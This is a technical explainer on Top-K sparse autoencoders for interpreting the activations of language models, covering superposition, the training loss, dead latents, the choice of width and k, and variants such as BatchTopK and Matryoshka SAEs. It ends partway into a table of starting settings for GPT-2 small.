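# Sparse autoencoders with Top-K activations: learning readable features and using them for steering, fine-tuning and other practical work

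## What a sparse autoencoder is and how Top-K selection works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rebuilds the vector of numbers that the larger network produces at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or even millions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or an apostrophe in a contraction. A Top-K sparse autoencoder, or k-sparse autoencoder, keeps the k strongest directions for each input and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors built it to classify images. Most recent work uses it to interpret language models, and a growing share tries to put the directions to practical use.

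### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Image models produce one for each image or patch of an image. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers.

In many layers, each number in an activation is the output of one unit, or neuron. Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from the vision model Inception v1, a neuron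 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

Directions do better than neurons. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turn this into a general hypothesis. Each feature (a property of the input) has a direction w_i, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength f_i of its feature:

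x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions it can hold that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the other. This interference stays low if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely present together.

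Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to inspect that had to store five features in two numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were usually present, the network learned to store the two most important ones at right angles and drop the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

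Recovering features from superposition takes a nonlinear step, as an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. The example stores two features, each on with probability p, as a single number, h = f_1 − f_2. A positive h means feature 1 is on, and a negative h means feature 2 is on. This reading is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². A decoder that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, therefore explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance, however rare the features are.

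Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features each align with one of two neurons and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the features remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build language models without superposition. Suppose that four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the network has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. This result helped persuade them to leave the network as it was and separate its features afterwards.

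### The encoder, the decoder and the Top-K operator

The SAE has to work backwards from the sum. It sees only activations, and from these it must learn both the directions and the amount of each direction in a given activation. It has one hidden layer, whose units are the latents. For an activation x with d numbers and a dictionary of n latents, the encoder and decoder are:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

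x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc has one row for each of the n latents. To score a latent, the encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with that latent's row, and adds the latent's bias from b_enc. TopK keeps the k highest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The n columns of W_dec are the decoder directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds b_pre back. Designers usually keep the decoder directions at length 1, so that a latent's value is also how far it moves the reconstruction. The width n is normally larger than d, and the ratio n/d is the expansion factor.

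*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) defines the Top-K operator through a threshold. Let τ_k(h) be the k-th largest number in the vector of scores h. Then TopK(h)_i equals h_i if h_i ≥ τ_k(h), and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes with each input so that k scores are kept. A negative score can be kept if fewer than k scores are positive. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) adds a ReLU to prevent this and reports that it makes no visible difference, because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

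Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction and nothing else:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The loss doesn't need a sparsity term because Top-K keeps only k latents active for each input. The reconstruction error then updates the weights of only those k latents.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In this example, each activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three latents, and the biases are zero. The input is x = (1.4, 0.8). The last column of the table gives the scores the latents would get with tied weights, where each encoder row is a copy of the corresponding decoder direction.

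| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder row | Score | Score with tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 1.48 |

The score of latent 1, for instance, is 1 × 1.4 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8. With k = 2, the SAE keeps latents 1 and 3, and the reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.8), which matches the input exactly. With k = 1, it keeps only latent 3, so the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8) and the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64.

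Keeping all three latents would be slightly worse than keeping two. The 0.1 on latent 2 is interference from the other two directions, and including it changes the reconstruction to (1.4, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.01. In a plane, only a zero encoder row has a zero dot product with both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so some interference on latent 2 is unavoidable. Top-K removes it by keeping only the two largest latents.

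With tied weights and k = 2, the SAE still selects latents 1 and 3, but their values are far too high. The reconstruction is about (2.29, 1.18), with a squared error of 0.94. The decoder directions of these two latents have a dot product of 0.6, so latent 1 gets its own 0.8 plus 0.6 × 1.0 from latent 3, and latent 3 gets an extra 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from latent 1. The decoder then adds the shared part twice. The untied encoder row (1, −0.75) avoids this because it is at right angles to latent 3's decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), so latent 3's part of the input does not affect latent 1's value. An encoder row is used to distinguish one feature from its neighbours, and the matching decoder direction represents what that feature adds, so the two may need different weights.

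Tied rows can still do better. In this example with k = 1, their error is 0.41, against 0.64 for untied rows, because the best coefficient for a vector of length 1 used alone is its dot product with the input.

Trained SAEs show the same separation. Bricken and colleagues found several latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). Their decoder directions were close together, but their encoder rows were further apart, which reduced the crosstalk. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues still tied the weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which halves the memory and leaves only one vector per latent to interpret. They saw no loss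 of performance on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, but some loss on the outputs of the layers' internal neurons. Tying the weights looks like an engineering trade-off that depends on where in the network the activations come from.

### ReLU, the L1 penalty and shrinkage

The SAEs that Bricken, Cunningham and their colleagues trained in 2023 did not use Top-K. They used ReLU, and a second term in the loss:

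z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

(Cunningham and colleagues leave out b_pre.) The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ReLU alone is not enough because it removes negative scores but can leave many small positive ones. Designers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they use the L1 norm instead.

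The L1 penalty reduces the values of active latents as well as the number of them. Consider a single latent whose correct value is a. Training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's learned value, and setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2. A latent whose correct value is below λ/2 goes to zero, as intended, but every latent that stays active ends up too low by λ/2, an error called shrinkage.

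The same thing happens in the worked example. With λ = 0.32 and the same decoder directions, the values that minimise the loss are 0.7 and 0.9 instead of the correct 0.8 and 1.0. The squared error rises from zero to 0.032, but the penalty falls from 0.576 to 0.512, so the total loss is lower. More training data or a better optimiser would not help, because the wrong values are the ones that minimise the loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes this argument in general and proposes an encoder that determines which latents are active separately from how strong they are, while Top-K removes the penalty altogether.

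To measure shrinkage, one can freeze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjust only the latents' values to get the best reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this test on an L1 SAE and a Top-K SAE. The L1 values rose by almost a quarter on average, and the adjustment closed 91% of that SAE's reconstruction gap. The Top-K values did not change on average. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, but in their models the adjustment closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and Top-K. Shrinkage is therefore probably not the only reason Top-K reconstructs better.

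The latent values in an L1 SAE are biased low, which matters when they are used as measurements, such as to set an alarm threshold or rank features by strength. Top-K also lets the designer choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, it gives every token the same number of latents, k, regardless of how much information the token carries.

### From sparse coding to language models

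Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which describes data as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to learn the dictionary from the data, without labels, and their approach became influential in image processing. Classical sparse coding methods are slow because they must search for the best small set of dictionary elements for each input, both during training and afterward. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with one pass through an encoder.

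The Top-K version dates from 2013. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, used tied weights and no nonlinearity except selecting the k largest units, to find out how much sparsity could achieve on its own. They also proved a condition under which this selects the right units. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two dictionary directions of length 1, and let the input be a sum of k directions with positive coefficients, the largest being z_1 and the smallest z_k. The k highest scores then belong to the correct directions whenever kμ ≤ z_k/(2z_1). This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the worked example, kμ is 1.6 and the bound is 0.4, yet the tied encoder still selects the correct pair. The theorem doesn't cover the values of the selected units, which the example showed can be badly wrong.

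Makhzani and Frey used their autoencoder for classification. They trained it on unlabelled images, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its hidden units. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 1,000 hidden units and k = 25 gave an error rate of 1.35%, compared with 7.20% for raw pixels and 1.95% for a denoising autoencoder, which learns by repairing corrupted images. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, 4,000 hidden units and k = 150 gave 8.6%, compared with 23% for raw pixels and 9.5% for the denoising autoencoder. For classification, they kept more units than in training (three times k on MNIST and twice k on NORB) because this worked slightly better.

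On MNIST, a large k produced small local strokes that a simple classifier could not combine, while k = 10 produced nearly whole digits and raised the error to 2.10%. Fine-tuning the whole network on labelled data shrank the k-sparse autoencoder's advantage over other methods. A single-layer k-sparse network then reached 1.08% error on MNIST, compared with 1.05% for a similar autoencoder trained with dropout, which switches off units at random.

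Researchers began using SAEs to interpret neural networks about ten years later, after SAEs already had practical uses. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict when the latent would be active. These predictions were more accurate than those for single neurons or for directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The same year, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model. Gao and colleagues brought Top-K selection to this work in 2024, when they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Researchers still dispute whether such latents match concepts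 that the network itself uses.

### Steering, probes, PEFT and LoRA

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The simplest edit adds a multiple of one direction, x′ = x + c·d_i, where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and c is a number the user picks. Clamping instead moves the latent from its current value z_i to a chosen value v, using x′ = x + (v − z_i)d_i. In the worked example, clamping latent 1 to zero turns (1.4, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.8). Both formulas edit the original activation rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

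A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, or the latents of an SAE, as its input. It is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of some property as σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For a single latent this becomes σ(w z_i + b), with only two numbers to learn, w and b. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation but not that the network uses it, so Shi and colleagues place such a result near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a nonlinear decoder can sometimes recover features in superposition that a linear one can't.

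Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a trained model to a new task by training a small number of parameters while the original weights stay frozen. It saves memory during training, and it lets one copy of a large model serve many tasks, each with its own small file of changes.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used form of PEFT. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

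where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is a small number such as 8 or 16. Training changes only A and B, and the constant α scales their effect. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model begins by behaving exactly like the original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of them. The columns of B are directions in the layer's output, much as decoder directions are, but nothing in ordinary LoRA training pushes any one of them towards a feature that a person could name.

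## Training a Top-K sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a Top-K SAE by running a model on a large body of text or images, collecting its activations at one layer, and fitting the encoder and decoder to those activations. The standard method comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, and most later work changes one part of it. Many users can skip training because researchers have published trained SAEs for several open models.

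### Using a published dictionary

OpenAI has released Top-K SAEs for GPT-2 small, including one with 32,768 latents and k = 32, and Joseph Bloom has released a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents for the same model. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and its SAEs with 32,000 to 524,000 latents were each trained on 8 billion tokens. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

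A dictionary only works on the model and layer it was trained on, with the same preprocessing. The preprocessing is easy to get wrong because it varies between encoders. For example, SAEBench's ReLU and Top-K encoders subtract the decoder's offset from the activation before scoring it, but its JumpReLU encoders don't.

The usual first check is to replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss, called the added loss in the rest of this section.

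Users can improve a published dictionary without training a new one from scratch. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder's activation function with a ratio of two polynomials. All latents share this ratio, which adds only 20 trainable parameters. They copy the published weights, fit the ratio to imitate the old activation function, and then fine-tune everything while holding the average number of active latents steady. On OpenAI's GPT-2 small dictionary with k = 32, the squared error fell by 9% and the added loss fell from 0.114 to 0.096. The upgrade takes from a few minutes to 90 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

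ReLU dictionaries gain far more from this than Top-K ones. On Pythia-160M, the squared error fell by 35% for a ReLU dictionary and by 5% for a Top-K dictionary of the same width. The upgraded Top-K dictionary no longer keeps exactly k latents for each input. Yin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the latents of an upgraded ReLU dictionary were as accurate as before, but they did not study whether the latents stayed as readable.

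### Choosing the layer and the data

Gao and colleagues chose layers near the end of the network, which should hold many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token. They used layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In GPT-2 small, latents from earlier layers were easier to describe as simple token patterns, while latents from later layers matched known concepts better. Early results from the last layer were worse than those from layer 8. The choice of layer therefore depends on whether the user cares more about wording or meaning.

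The training data should resemble the inputs on which the dictionary will be used, since a latent learns only from inputs that activate it. Gao and colleagues cut their text into pieces of 64 tokens, and they list this short length as a limitation because GPT-4's more interesting behaviour may need longer contexts. Researchers usually shuffle the activations so that a batch doesn't consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents.

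Before training, Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each activation vector's entries from every entry, then scaled the vector to length 1. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others, so without scaling it would dominate the squared error.

### Setting the width and k

A wider dictionary and a larger k both reduce the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to Top-K SAEs that they had trained on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling:

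L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the unexplained variance, n is the width, and the second term is the part of L that remains however large n is. The formula gives the following values.

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

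At a width of 131,072, raising k from 32 to 128 helps about as much as making the dictionary 18 times wider. Raising k also takes much less computation, because most of the computation goes into scoring every latent, and that amount is the same for any k.

The error floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect that part of each activation has little structure to learn. When they trained SAEs on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, the error fell much more slowly with width than it did on the real activations, with an exponent of −0.04 compared with about −0.26.

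Low error is a poor reason to keep raising k. As k approaches the dimension of the activation, an SAE can reach low error by learning the few hundred directions that explain the most variance and using them on almost every input. In GPT-2 small, which has 768-dimensional activations, Gao and colleagues saw this begin around k = 256 and become pronounced at k = 512. When this happens, many latents are active on a large share of tokens, and the error barely changes with width. Known concepts also become harder to find in single latents, and removing one latent changes the model's predictions for a wide range of tokens instead of a few.

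Latents can become less readable long before that point. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of several image models. For one, a vision transformer, raising k from 32 to 128 increased the explained variance from 78% to 84%, but reduced the average similarity between images that activated the same latent from 0.35 to 0.16 (a score of 1 would mean identical embeddings).

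If k is too small, the reconstruction leaves out real features and the added loss is high. In GPT-2 small, single latents matched known concepts best at intermediate values of k. A sensible range for a first attempt is 32 to 128, with the lower end for readable latents and the upper end for faithful reconstruction.

A narrow dictionary has room only for common features, and larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k. A wide dictionary takes more compute to train, and its extra latents may die or may divide existing features more finely. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose the width, because an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited width could store every possible activation as its own direction and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

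Tests on known concepts suggest that current SAEs make poor use of very large widths. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B at widths from 16,384 to 524,288 and measured how accurately a single latent could detect each of various concepts. Accuracy rose by only about 0.6 percentage points when BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, two relatives of Top-K described below, were made 32 times wider. These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, which is little for the largest widths. However, the Gemma Scope dictionary with 524,000 latents was trained on 8 billion tokens and scored about the same (77%).

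Vafaii and colleagues blame the single-pass encoder, which has trouble separating overlapping features, and the slow learning of rare features, whose decoder directions receive few updates. Their method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with an iterative process that works out the latents for each input, and it corrects the updates for how often each latent is active. Its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% over the same widths, and it matched the Gemma Scope dictionary after about 6 million tokens. BeFOND needs more computation per token, so it reduces computing time much less than it reduces the amount of data needed.

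### Initialising the SAE and preventing dead latents

A latent that never makes the top k receives no update from the reconstruction error, so it may never become useful. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. In their tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite a 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic trained in 2024, in which only 12 million latents still activated. Dead latents waste computation and leave the SAE with a smaller dictionary than its width suggests.

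Two measures prevent most of this. The first is to initialize each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction, then let the two diverge during training. At the start, each latent therefore activates on inputs that resemble what it adds to the reconstruction, so using it tends to reduce the error. This initialization also lowers the final error substantially.

The second is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. After the ordinary reconstruction x̂, the SAE has an error e = x − x̂. The trainer takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is then

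L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents are thereby trained on whatever the active latents miss, and some become useful enough to enter the top k. The extra term adds about 10% to the computation. On very large runs it occasionally produced invalid numbers, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero when that happened.

The trainer should plot the share of dead latents throughout the run. With either measure in place, this share usually spikes early in training and then declines, so a high early value is not a concern. If it stays high, a lower learning rate sometimes helps.

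Gao and colleagues also initialize the offset b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of activations, and they rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each step. An L1 SAE needs this rescaling because training could otherwise reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder directions. A Top-K SAE doesn't need it, but the rescaling still lowers the error slightly.

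### Running the training and deciding when to stop

Gao and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a constant learning rate and batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work. Batch size made little difference to the final error once they had adjusted the other settings, so large batches are mainly useful for spreading the work over many processors. They also kept a running average of the weights, which makes training a little less sensitive to the learning rate.

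Wider SAEs need a lower learning rate and more data. The highest learning rate at which training converged fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the SAE's width, so an SAE four times as wide needs half the rate. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the tokens by about 1.5 and the total computation by about 3.

Training to convergence gives the lowest error but uses a lot of computation for small improvements. Another option is to stop at the lowest error that a given computing budget allows, which favours a wider dictionary with less training. Gao and colleagues doubt this goal, because users want good latents and a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily without having better ones. They recommend a token budget between the two. A practical rule is to stop when the error, the added loss and the share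 of dead latents have all levelled off on held-out data.

The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, with the SAE split 512 ways across processors. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end, but computing time ran out before the SAE converged.

When this SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the performance on another common measure, which compares the loss they added with the loss added by setting the activations to zero. The comparison with training computation is more informative, because zeroing a layer of the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the second measure.

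### When inputs need different numbers of latents

Gao and colleagues compared Top-K with ReLU and two newer designs on GPT-2 small and found that Top-K had the best overall balance of sparsity and reconstruction error. Its lead over ReLU grew as the autoencoders got wider. Its latents were also easier to describe with simple token patterns, which captured over 1.5 times as many of their activations with slightly less precision.

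Because k is the same for every token, a simple token such as a comma may activate weak, meaningless latents to reach k, while a complex one loses features that matter. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, probably because the model had accumulated more features by then. They call the fixed number "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number of active latents per token.

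BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the B × k highest scores across a batch of B inputs instead of the k highest for each input, so the number kept can vary between inputs. For example, if k = 2 and a batch has one token with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and another with scores of 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, Top-K keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only the score of 2 for the second. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the scores are correct, the total squared error falls from 9.05 to 0.14.

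Real gains are much smaller than in this example. Bussmann and colleagues reported lower error than Top-K on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and about the same error as JumpReLU.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ_i. The latent keeps its score h_i if h_i > θ_i and becomes zero otherwise, so the number of active latents can vary. A small change in θ_i either does nothing or switches a latent on or off, so training has to use an approximate gradient. It also needs a penalty on the number of active latents.

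Yin and colleagues measured JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs with similar sparsity on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents. The JumpReLU SAE, with 155 active latents on average, had a squared error of 1.34 and an added loss of 0.116. The Top-K SAE, with 160 active latents, had a squared error of 1.30 and an added loss of 0.125. In the JumpReLU SAE, 19% of latents were dead, compared with 0.5% in the Top-K SAE. At this size, letting the number of active latents vary seems to make little difference to the average error.

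After training, BatchTopK normally uses one fixed threshold so that an input's latents don't depend on the rest of the batch. However, Vafaii and colleagues prove that when features overlap, comparing one score with a fixed threshold cannot in general give the exact probability that a feature is present. Their proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not Top-K, where whether a latent is active depends on how its score ranks against the others for the same input.

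After training, a Top-K SAE can also run with a different k or with a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues found that keeping fewer latents than in training raises the error gradually, and that in this range a threshold works as well as a fixed number of latents. Keeping slightly more latents than in training reduces the error a little, but keeping many more makes it substantially worse, because the SAE was not trained to give the extra latents sensible values. They fixed this by training on k and 4k at once, with the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8, which slightly raises the error at k itself.

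### Penalties before the Top-K step

Latents that fall just outside the top k cause this problem because nothing in ordinary training controls their scores. Jacquier and colleagues add a penalty on the scores before the selection takes place. Let a be the vector of scores after ReLU and z the vector after Top-K. Their first penalty is the sum of the scores that Top-K throws away:

R_1 = ‖a − z‖₁

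The penalty pushes each latent to be either clearly active or close to zero. It does not apply to the latents that Top-K keeps, so their values do not shrink as they would under an ordinary L1 penalty.

The second penalty is a ratio of two norms:

R_2 = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂

The denominator is the ordinary length of the vector. Four scores of 1 and a single score of 2 both give a length of 2, but the ratio is 4/2 = 2 for the four scores and 2/2 = 1 for the single score, so the penalty favours using fewer latents. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the ratio, so this penalty doesn't shrink the values either.

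Both penalties apply only to latents that are in the top k for at least one input in the batch. The other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error to counteract a penalty, so penalizing them would cause many to die. In one test of the first penalty, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on three image models and two image collections, with k set to 32, 64 and 128. In every case, the first penalty made the images that activate each latent more alike and left the reconstruction about as good as before. The size of the gain depended heavily on the model. At k = 32, the average similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.29 for the vision transformer on one collection, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2 on the other.

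The similarity score uses the same image model that the SAE decomposes, so it is useful to check the result against human labels. For the vision transformer at k = 32, the share of a latent's activating images that belonged to their most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

The second penalty brought smaller gains in similarity, but it made the SAE less dependent on the exact k. Keeping fewer latents than in training harmed reconstruction less, and a classifier needed fewer latents to recognise an image. With either penalty, keeping too many latents no longer raised the error. Nobody has yet shown the same gains on language models, so for SAEs trained on text, these penalties are still experimental and worth comparing with training without them.

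### Splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, the several base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found correspond to a single latent in their smallest dictionary. Splitting is often harmless, and it helps when the user wants fine distinctions. It is a nuisance when someone wants to steer or monitor base64 with a single latent, because each latent covers only part of the concept.

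Feature absorption is more harmful because it makes latents miss cases they should detect, and these misses are hard to notice. David Chanin and colleagues named it in 2024, after finding latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but failed to activate on some words starting with that letter.

A small example shows why training encourages it. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "snake" then produces the activation p + q. Two latents with directions p and q would both be active on it. The SAE can reconstruct the same activation with one latent if it learns the direction (p + q)/√2 for "snake" and gives the S latent the encoder row p − q. The S latent still scores 1 on other S words, but on "snake" it scores 1 − 1 = 0. The snake latent reconstructs p + q by itself, which frees one of the k places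 for another latent and lowers the total error.

Absorption lowers the reconstruction error, and the training loss doesn't penalize the S latent for the S words it misses. Reading the latent's strongest examples doesn't reveal the problem either, because they all start with S. Finding it requires a test that counts the missed words. A smaller k makes the freed place among the k active latents more useful, and a wider dictionary leaves more room for specific latents such as "snake", so both are likely to increase absorption.

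Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 latents, the next the first 4,000, and the largest all of them. Each dictionary reconstructs the activation using only its own latents, and the loss is the sum of their errors. In the example, if the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the snake latent, its squared error on "snake" is ‖p + q‖² = 2 when the S latent is inactive and 1 when it activates with a value of 1. Training therefore favors early latents that stay general.

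Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and somewhat worse reconstruction. Of the encoder-based designs that Vafaii and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B at a width of 524,288, the Matryoshka SAE had the best single-latent accuracy (77.4%). BatchTopK did better at changing one attribute of a subject, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others. A Matryoshka SAE is probably the better choice when the user needs one dependable latent for a broad concept.

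### Reducing the cost

After Top-K selects the active latents, almost all the other computation in a training step can skip the inactive ones. Gao and colleagues wrote code that does this, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. Most of the remaining computation is in the encoder, which has to score every latent on every input.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that work by dividing the dictionary among smaller SAEs, called experts. A small routing network estimates which expert suits each activation, and only that expert processes it. An extra loss term favors spreading the inputs evenly across experts, since otherwise a few might receive all of them.

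On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary Top-K SAEs with about a tenth of the computation, but they reconstructed worse at equal width. Features do not divide cleanly into groups, so several experts have to learn the same one, and 5 to 10% of the decoder directions had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary. Switch SAEs also did less well on the outputs of attention and MLP layers than on the residual stream. They make sense for a dictionary that would otherwise take too much computation to train, but the duplicates are a needless complication for a small one.

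A cheap final stage can reduce the added loss. Ordinary training treats all errors of the same size alike, although some affect the model's predictions far more than others. "End-to-end" training deals with this by running the rest of the language model on each reconstruction and penalising changes in its output, which is slow. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, does it only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

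L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

KL is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change when it uses the reconstruction. For each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so the two terms have equal size. This avoids searching for the right weight, which matters because the two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls steadily to zero.

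This stage removed 20 to 50% of the added loss on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data for k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20, it did worse and had not fully converged.

Karvonen found that other small corrections, such as adapting the language model to the SAE, gave similar gains, but the gains were not additive. Ordinary training seems to leave one kind of error that several methods can easily correct. On other measures of latent quality, some scores rose and others fell, so the stage is worth adding when faithful reconstruction matters, but its value is less clear when the user only wants readable latents.

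### Starting values for GPT-2 small

The following settings suit a first Top-K SAE on GPT-2 small. The width, batch size and number of tokens come from Mudide and colleagues, the last row from Karvonen, and most of the rest from Gao and colleagues.

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
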